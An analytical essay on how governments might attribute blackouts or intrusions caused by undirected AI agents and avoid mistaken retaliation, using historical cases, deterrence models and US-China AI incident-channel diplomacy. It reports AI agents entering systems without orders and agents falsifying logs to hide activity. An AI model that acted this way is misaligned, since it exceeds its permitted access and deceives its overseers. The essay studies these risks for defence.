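The battleship USS Maine blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing more than 260 of its crew. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans already wanted the United States to intervene. In March a US naval court concluded that a mine had destroyed the ship, though it did not say who had laid it. A Spanish inquiry blamed an explosion inside the ship, and Spain offered to submit the question to arbitration. By the end of April the two countries were at war. In a 1976 study, the US admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the cause was probably internal, most likely a fire in a coal bunker next to the ammunition, though some later researchers disagreed.

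On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It had no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked its flight. India said nothing publicly for two days, then announced that a malfunction during maintenance had launched the missile by accident. It later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return, but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong on the Indian side.

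On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, a missile killed two men in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press quoted an unnamed US intelligence official who said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a report it later withdrew. Within hours President Biden said that, judging by its path, the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia. The next day Poland and NATO said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile, which Ukraine's president at first denied.

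In the two missile cases, governments had radar evidence that did not depend on anyone's honesty, because several countries can track the same flight path. Few or no people died and no further missiles followed, so waiting a day carried little risk. Neither Pakistan nor NATO wanted a war. After the Maine explosion, Americans had hundreds of dead, no independent evidence and a reason to fight Spain anyway. Historians therefore disagree about how much the explosion contributed to the war, and it would be a mistake to treat wrong attribution as the only cause.

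An AI-caused blackout would lack some of the things that helped in 2022. Radar can't track an agent's commands, which may pass through hijacked routers in several countries. The nearest substitute is the AI company's records, but the company may be in the suspected country. The blackout might also still be spreading while leaders met, so waiting would look risky. Even the Indian case is only partly reassuring, because the government took two days to explain itself in public, although it knew the truth and had a military hotline to Pakistan.

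### Whether the rival would answer

A state that did not cause an incident sees retaliation for it as an unprovoked attack. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes how inadvertent escalation begins when one side crosses a line that it considers unimportant but the other considers serious. Suppose the United States disables a Chinese power station in response to a blackout that it wrongly blames on China. Beijing thinks the United States has started a war, while Washington thinks the matter is settled. If China then disables two American power stations, each government can honestly tell its public that it is only responding. Johnson also warns that AI may leave both sides less time to correct such a misunderstanding.

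A Cato Institute study of cyber actions between rival states from 2000 to 2016 found that attacks neither led to further attacks nor deterred them. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) used simulations and surveys and found that cyber operations offer an "offramp". A leader who can respond with a cyberattack may feel less need to respond with missiles.

These findings may not apply to an incident that nobody ordered. States that launch cyberattacks on each other usually limit the damage because they want to avoid war, but an AI agent pursuing a task may cause damage that no government would have chosen. The record also lacks the most dangerous case, because no two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength have yet used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized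 crises?* finds no basis in the research for confidence that cyber operations would calm such a crisis.

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis offer a way to reconcile these views in *The escalation inversion and other oddities of situational cyber stability* (2020). In ordinary times, cyber operations reduce the pressure to fight because states accept them as an alternative. In an acute crisis, they increase it. Cyber weapons work best by surprise, so a state that expects war is tempted to use them early, and its opponent has reason to see an intrusion as the start of that war. An AI-caused blackout that would be a diplomatic nuisance in ordinary times could therefore look like the start of an invasion during a crisis.

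Even severe crises usually end without a great-power war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the Cold War stayed cold because people kept managing a high risk, sometimes only just. Leaders had hours to decide, ways to communicate and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. One of their models estimates the chance that a smaller war becomes a great-power war by multiplying four terms:

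P = rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

When de-escalation nearly always works, a small change in the last term can have a large effect on the number of wars. If leaders defuse 96 of every 100 dangerous crises instead of 98, the number of wars doubles from two to four. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to give leaders less time and to fill the information they rely on with fakes, but they do not estimate the size of either effect. They also note that AI could improve crisis management.

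### Routes to nuclear escalation

An intrusion could frighten a nuclear-armed state without damaging anything. Acton studies cyber interference with nuclear weapons and the systems that support them, including early-warning satellites and the communications leaders use to give orders. He describes three ways a state might wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack.

Spying could look like an attack. Defenders who find an intruder's program may need days to work out what it does. Even if it only copies data, the security hole it used could let in a more harmful program. An AI agent ordered to map a military network, like the one in the hypothetical mapping mission, could therefore alarm defenders while doing exactly what its operators wanted.

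Malware could also spread further than its makers planned. Some US satellites and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so malware aimed at conventional forces could reach nuclear ones. The makers can't easily test for this, because they never have a complete copy of the enemy's network. An agent that chooses its own path makes the problem worse, because it may go somewhere nobody predicted.

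The victim could blame the wrong state. Cold War strategists sometimes worried about catalytic war, in which a third country tricks the two superpowers into fighting each other. Acton considers the Cold War version absurd, because a nuclear war would have hurt even countries that stayed out of it. He thinks an accidental version is now plausible, since several countries may be spying on the same nuclear systems for their own reasons. The victim could find one country's malware during a confrontation with another and blame its opponent. An AI system that nobody directed would be another possible intruder, and no government could acknowledge the intrusion as its own.

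A plain malfunction could have the same effect. If an old component in a warning system fails during a crisis, officials who fear hackers may blame them. A well-designed cyberattack can look like a malfunction, so finding no sign of an intruder would not fully reassure the officials.

How the state responds depends on what it fears. Russia or China might fear an imminent US strike on their nuclear weapons and feel pressure to use or disperse them first. The United States is less afraid of losing its weapons, but it might interpret interference with its early-warning system as preparation for a nuclear strike. US policy in 2018 openly allowed for a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. In either case, threats or a raised alert level are more likely than a launch, but these steps would make the next mistake more dangerous.

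Acton recognises that leaders who know their attribution is uncertain may respond less forcefully. The wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer support this, as their players did not launch nuclear weapons merely because their command systems were vulnerable. But the players were not responding to malware they had just found in a real command system.

He proposes that only a head of state or government should be able to approve cyber operations against another country's nuclear systems. This would help with operations that people plan, but an autonomous agent could enter such a system without anyone having planned or approved it. For the rule to cover agents, a government would have to forbid them from entering whole classes of networks and test whether they obeyed.

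### Which premises hold up

The best-supported premise is that the victim will learn the truth late, because a state under suspicion would be less forthcoming than OpenAI was and harder to believe. The premise that the victim will suspect a rival first is strong during a confrontation but fairly weak otherwise.

AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems without orders, but nobody has shown that one would black out a region. An unordered blackout is likely to become more plausible as agents improve and companies give them control of more equipment. The routes to nuclear escalation hardly depend on a blackout, because an intrusion into a sensitive network could be enough to trigger it.

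The weakest premise in the argument that blaming a rival would lead to war is that the accusing state would retaliate forcefully, as long as the attribution remains in doubt, few people have died and the suspect has nuclear weapons. Surveys and wargames both suggest this. Thousands of deaths or an intelligence report that sounded certain would make retaliation more likely. It is harder to judge whether the rival would respond with force too, because the evidence of restraint comes mostly from peacetime and from attackers who were careful to avoid war.

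When there is no wider crisis, an AI-caused blackout would probably lead to accusations, sanctions and perhaps a retaliatory cyberattack. The same blackout during a blockade of Taiwan could lead to war, because the United States would already be moving forces and China would have little time to show that it was not responsible.

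## How sure a government should be before it acts

Players in the wargames seem to have shown restraint because they were unsure who the attacker was, but restraint has a downside if the suspect is guilty. How much doubt should stop a government depends on what it would gain by punishing the right state and what harm it would do by punishing the wrong one.

Call the gain B and the harm L, and let p be the probability that the suspected state is guilty. B includes stopping an attack that is still under way and discouraging the next one. L includes deaths in an innocent country, compensation, and any war that follows. Compared with not retaliating, the expected result of retaliating is

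pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when

p > L / (L + B)

If B is 10 and L is 90, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. Nobody can measure B and L precisely, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. A government that thinks the harm from a mistaken strike would be nine times the benefit of a correct one should want to be more than 90 percent sure.

Each response has its own threshold. These numbers are invented:

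| Response | B | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a few officials | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Disabling servers in the suspected country | 6 | 18 | 0.75 |
| Bombing the suspected unit | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |

A government that is 80 percent sure could therefore impose the sanctions and disable the servers, but should not carry out a bombing. This fits the prevailing legal view that a harsher response needs more proof. Measures that are appropriate whatever the cause don't require any minimum level of certainty about it.

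The usual vocabulary of intelligence reports is too coarse for deciding whether to act. On the ODNI scale, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, so it doesn't tell a leader who wants to be at least 90 percent sure whether the evidence is good enough. The leader has to ask for a number, and analysts may be reluctant to give one.

### What one clue is worth

In a hypothetical case, a blackout hits a country with one obvious enemy. Before examining the control systems, analysts put the probability at 0.6 that the enemy state caused it, 0.1 that an AI system caused it without direction, and 0.3 that it was an accident. Then they find signs of a technique typical of the enemy's hackers. The probability of finding those signs is 0.8 if the enemy state caused the blackout, 0.05 if an undirected AI system did, and 0.02 if it was an accident, since an engineer's repair tool might leave similar traces.

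To update their estimate, the analysts multiply each starting probability by the chance of finding the technique, then divide the state's product by the sum of all the products.

| Cause | Starting probability | Chance of the technique | Product | Chance if agents imitate the group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy state | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.8 | 0.480 |
| AI system | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
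| Accident | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.491 | | 0.546 |
| Probability that the state is guilty | | | 0.978 | | 0.879 |

In the first case p is 0.480/0.491, or 0.978, so the government is sure enough to retaliate. If AI agents have picked up the group's habits, as the agents in *Synthetic APTs* partly did on instruction, p falls to 0.879 and the government should hold back. The state and the blackout are the same in both cases, and an AI system is still an unlikely culprit at 11 percent, but the threshold of 0.9 is high enough for that to change the decision.

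The starting probabilities matter as much as the clue. During a military confrontation, the same analysts might begin with 0.8 for the state, 0.05 for an AI system and 0.15 for an accident. Even with imitation, p would be 0.95, and the government would retaliate on the same technical evidence that had not been enough in peacetime. The extra confidence comes from what officials believed before anyone examined the machines. But the threshold should also rise during a confrontation, because a rival already on alert is more likely to respond to a mistaken strike by going to war. If L rises to 250, the threshold is 0.96 and the government should still wait.

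### What the true cause is worth

Investigation has value if it could change the decision. A government that knew the true cause would retaliate only against a guilty state, so its expected gain would be pB.

In the first case, retaliating at once has an expected gain of 0.978 × 10 − 0.022 × 90, or about 7.8. If the government knew the true cause, its expected gain would be 9.8, so learning the cause is worth 2.0 units. In the second case, the government's best choice without more information is not to retaliate, which gains nothing. If it knew the cause, it could punish a guilty state without the risk of hitting an innocent one, and its expected gain would be 8.8. Imitation by AI agents has therefore made knowing the cause more than four times as valuable.

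Information is most valuable at the threshold, where it is worth 9 units. It prevents mistaken strikes when a government is sure enough to act and allows justified ones when it is not. A government that is 99 percent sure gains little from another week of forensics. These figures are upper limits, because real investigations rarely remove all doubt.

### The case against waiting

Waiting may make retaliation less useful. The attackers may move their servers, allies may lose interest, and other states may conclude that they could attack without being punished. In the first case above, waiting to learn the truth is worthwhile only if retaliation keeps at least about four-fifths of its value. In the second, waiting is better than striking now or giving up, as long as a later response would still achieve something and the delay does no harm.

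Waiting may well do harm, because if the state is guilty and about to strike again, an immediate response might prevent a second blackout. If that doubles B to 20, the threshold falls to 90/110, or 0.82, and a government that is 87.9 percent sure passes it. This only shows that retaliating now is better than never retaliating. Retaliating now would gain 6.7 on average, while waiting, suffering the second blackout and then punishing the state if it is guilty would gain 8.8. Striking at once would be justified only if preventing the second blackout were worth more than 12.4 units, which exceeds the original gain of 10 from retaliation.

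Steps that don't depend on knowing the cause, such as disconnecting the control network, may also prevent a second blackout. Punishment can still deter if it comes later. Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions more than six months after the attack on Poland's energy sites.

A stronger objection to waiting is that certainty may never come. The Polish investigators lost the contents of the device through which the attackers entered the second heating plant, and waiting will not recover them. If a government always waits until it is 90 percent sure, an attacker also learns how much confusion it needs to create, and could avoid punishment by keeping one other explanation plausible. So a rule that is sensible for one incident may encourage more of them. The calculation above leaves out this effect because it begins after the incident has happened.

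### When blaming pays

Two formal models include the attacker's decision. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with one possible attacker and one victim. An attacker that is vulnerable to blame loses something if the victim blames it, for instance because the victim can hit back or because exposure would embarrass it. An invulnerable attacker loses nothing, and a victim that blames it ends up worse off, for instance by looking powerless.

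A victim who isn't sure which kind it faces should blame only if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C)

Here g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the loss from blaming an invulnerable one, and n is the loss from doing nothing, such as public anger. If n is zero, this has the same form as L/(L + B), and with g at 10 and C at 90, the threshold is again 0.9. If public anger raises n to 9, the threshold falls to 0.81. A government that is 87.9 percent sure would then act, even though its evidence hasn't improved. This is rational for the government in the model, but an innocent country could be blamed as a result.

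A vulnerable attacker might gain 3 from an attack and lose 10 if blamed. It should then attack a hesitant victim only when it thinks there is less than a 3/10 chance that the victim can see that the attacker is vulnerable. An invulnerable attacker always attacks.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that tolerating an attack is often rational. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria probably knew who was responsible but did not immediately acknowledge the attack or accuse Israel. It had no good way to retaliate, and an accusation without retaliation would have made it look weak. Edwards and colleagues also find that better attribution rarely deters attacks on its own. A victim does better to make attacks less profitable, for example through stronger defences, or to make being blamed more harmful to the attacker.

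The game shows how an accident could end a peace between two rivals. The victim of the accident blames its rival, which then has to decide whether to attack. If the conditions for blame and for attack both hold, the peace ends although neither side wanted to end it. Unequal skill at attribution makes this worse. A country that can't tell who is attacking it is an easy target, and may decide to attack first because it has little to lose. Edwards and colleagues suggest that peace could be more stable if both sides improved their attribution, so a government may benefit from helping its rival investigate.

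### Hiding behind other suspects

Edwards and colleagues' model has only one possible attacker, so it offers little help in choosing between suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) allows any number of possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and the defender then receives an unreliable signal. The defender can see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong suspect. It retaliates against a suspect when the probability it assigns to that suspect's guilt reaches 1 − y, where y is the benefit of correct retaliation. This is the L/(L + B) rule with B and L scaled to add up to 1, so that y equals B and 1 − y equals L.

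Their main finding is that one state's aggression protects other attackers. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender will suspect it more after every incident and suspect other states less. Those states then run less risk and attack more often. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States habitually retaliated against Russia and China after every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. The Russian makers of Olympic Destroyer exploited this kind of habit when they planted clues pointing to North Korea.

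A government can take serious action on a wrong first suspicion. The United States wrongly blamed Iraq for the 1998 intrusions into U.S. military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to originate.

### How better evidence can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that better attribution can encourage attacks. In their example there is one possible attacker, which would lose three times as much from retaliation as it would gain from an attack. The defender is willing to retaliate when it is at least 50 percent sure. At first its only clue is suspicious traffic. Then it discovers a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and learns to find it some of the time.

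| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack leaves no clue | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Attack leaves suspicious traffic only | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Attack leaves the identifying code | 0 | 1/4 |
| Suspicious traffic appears without an attack | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Resulting chance of an attack | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Chance of retaliation for suspicious traffic only | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before the discovery, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time. The probability of an attack that leaves suspicious traffic is then 1/4 × 3/4, which equals the 3/4 × 1/4 probability of a false alarm. When the defender sees suspicious traffic, it is therefore 50 percent sure that it has been attacked, and it retaliates only some of the time. If attacks were rarer, the defender would never retaliate, so attacking would be worthwhile. More frequent attacks would lead it to always retaliate, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile.

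After the discovery, suspicious traffic without the code looks less like an attack, because a real one might well have left the code. The defender therefore becomes more reluctant to retaliate for traffic alone. The code appears in only a quarter of attacks, too seldom to deter them by itself, so the attacker attacks more often, until the defender is again 50 percent sure that traffic without the code comes from an attack. That happens when attacks occur a third of the time (1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 × 1/4). As a result, the defender suffers more attacks despite having strictly better information.

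This is consistent with the finding that knowing the true cause was worth 8.8 units. Once an incident has happened, more information can only make retaliation more accurate. The damage comes earlier, when attackers who know how the defender reasons decide whether to attack. It also depends on the attackers knowing what the defender can detect, so a secret improvement can't backfire. Even known improvements don't always backfire. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence always gets stronger when the defender has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks and correctly identifies who launched them. Detecting more attacks but mixing up who launched them can weaken deterrence. In another of their examples, Iran gets better at noticing Israeli attacks but mistakes many of them for Saudi ones. It loses confidence in all its accusations and stops retaliating, so Israel and Saudi Arabia attack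 at every opportunity.

They propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, which makes all attackers attack less often. Under the best policy, the defender retaliates more than it would otherwise want to after some signals, but it may retaliate less after ambiguous ones. In an earlier essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same economists advised the United States to respond aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't. In the model, the defender suffers when it punishes an innocent state, but that state never starts a war in reply, so aggressive retaliation between nuclear powers looks safer than it is.

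### A suspect that nobody can deter

Both models assume that attackers weigh the consequences, but the threat of retaliation may not deter an AI agent. In the first model, such an agent resembles an invulnerable attacker, which attacks regardless of how the victim responds. In the second, incidents it causes can count as false alarms, because the defender sees signs of an attack that no state carried out.

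In the example, AI-caused incidents make a state that can be deterred more likely to attack when the defender has only suspicious traffic to go on. If these incidents raise the chance of a false alarm from 1/4 to 1/3, the state attacks 31 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. If they raise it to 1/2, the state attacks at every opportunity, because even certain retaliation for suspicious traffic would add only 1/4 to its risk of punishment (3/4 − 1/2), which is less than the 1/3 the attack is worth.

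The defender trusts its evidence less. The state also has less reason to hold back from attacking if it expects to be blamed for what escaped AI agents do anyway.

Louder threats against the suspected state would not fix this. Baliga and colleagues recommend aiming threats at the attackers who respond to them most, who need not be the ones who attack most. An AI agent would respond least, but the company that runs it does respond to fines and liability. Rules that keep AI agents inside their test environments would reduce false alarms and therefore also help deter foreign armies.

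### Getting the answer sooner

The quickest way to test whether an AI system caused an incident is to ask the companies that run such systems. The government in the earlier example, which is 87.9 percent sure that the state is guilty, gives the main AI laboratories a list of times, commands and server names, and asks them to search their records for an agent acting without direction. If a search would find such an agent 90 percent of the time, and it finds nothing, the product for the AI system falls from 0.060 to 0.006. The probability that the state is guilty rises to 0.976, which reverses the effect of the imitation after a few days of searching.

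The result depends on whose records the searchers can see. If half of the AI agents that might have carried out the attack run on freely downloadable models, outside any company's control, the search would find only 45 percent of them. Finding nothing would then raise the probability to 0.92, barely above the threshold. If the agent escaped from a laboratory in the suspected country, American companies would find nothing.

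Records can also be false. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Investigators should prefer records that the agent could not reach, such as a copy of the model's output that the company stores on a separate system.

A foreign laboratory could also rewrite its logs after an incident. To guard against this, laboratories could send a neutral body a short digital fingerprint of their logs every day. Changing the logs later would change the fingerprint, so after a blackout, foreign engineers could check whether a particular day's records had been altered. They would need to see only those records, which would protect most of the laboratory's secrets. The fingerprint would not prove that the original logs were complete or truthful. For that, engineers from both countries would have to examine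 the machines together, and they would need to agree on the terms before a crisis.

Companies must also tell governments when they lose control of an agent. In the United States, the main rules so far are state laws. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California shortens this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

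If a government needs weeks to prepare a cyberattack, as the expert in the CSIS game expected, 72 hours is soon enough to help. It is too late for a government considering a missile strike the same night. Fifteen days is too late for most of the important decisions in a crisis.

These deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident, not when it happens. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that one of its agents had entered an Australian health portal. Even if both laws had applied, a report on day 57 in New York or day 69 in California would still have been on time. Faster detection would have helped far more than a shorter deadline. A government facing an unexplained blackout could also ask every large developer to state within a few hours whether it can account for all of its agents. If a developer replied that it didn't know yet, leaders would at least know that the AI explanation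 had not been ruled out.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

None of these laws helps if the agent belongs to a laboratory in a rival country, a problem the United States and China have begun to address. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026, and the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

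China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

The governments did not publicly define what would trigger a message. In mid-November, just before the next talks, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers:

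- Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely one was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought word of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

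The Hugging Face intrusion would have met Triolo's trigger if the victim had been in the other country, but it probably did too little harm to meet Chan's. A low trigger would produce many messages about minor intrusions, which might annoy the recipients but would give both sides practice. With a high trigger, the two sides might not use the channel until the first disaster. Chan's trigger would also not cover an agent that enters a sensitive military network and only looks around, although such an intrusion could badly frighten a nuclear power.

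Triolo pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on what it doesn't know. He also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff.

### What the November talks produced

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

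Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

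If both sides kept to that understanding, it would prevent a machine from ordering retaliation based on its own reading of the evidence. It would not clearly cover an agent that is ordered to map a foreign grid but opens the breakers, because a human started the operation and nobody planned a major operation. Neither Trump's announcement nor Bessent's account explained what would trigger the incident channel. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

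### Whether anyone would believe a notice

The governments that would use the channel distrust each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official who thinks of Chinese AI as a weapon may suspect that a notice about an escaped Chinese agent is a cover story.

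A notice's value as evidence depends on its timing. Suppose the government that is 87.9 percent sure is the United States, the suspect is China, and any escaped agent would have come from a Chinese laboratory. If China blames an escaped agent only after the United States has accused it, the probability of guilt falls only to 84 percent, assuming as before that 60 percent of guilty governments and 90 percent of innocent ones would offer that explanation.

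A notice that arrives before the victim has named a suspect is more convincing, because a guilty government would be drawing attention to itself. If a guilty government would send such an early notice only 5 percent of the time, and an innocent one would manage to send one 50 percent of the time, the notice lowers the probability of guilt to 44 percent, which is too low even for the sanctions in the first table. But if early notices work this well, guilty governments have a reason to send them. Once they send them 30 percent of the time, the probability of guilt after an early notice is 83 percent.

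Details that the victim can check would make a false notice harder to prepare. Beijing could name the machines the agent was using, say which commands would stop it, and predict what it would do next. Each detail would help the victim even if the notice were dishonest. These details would also reveal something about Chinese models and security, and Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

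When a channel works, silence also becomes evidence of guilt. If an innocent Beijing would send an early notice half the time and a guilty one only 5 percent of the time, hearing nothing should raise Washington's estimate of the probability that Beijing is guilty from 88 to 93 percent, which is above the threshold for bombing. An innocent government could end up above that threshold simply because its laboratory had not yet noticed that an agent was missing.
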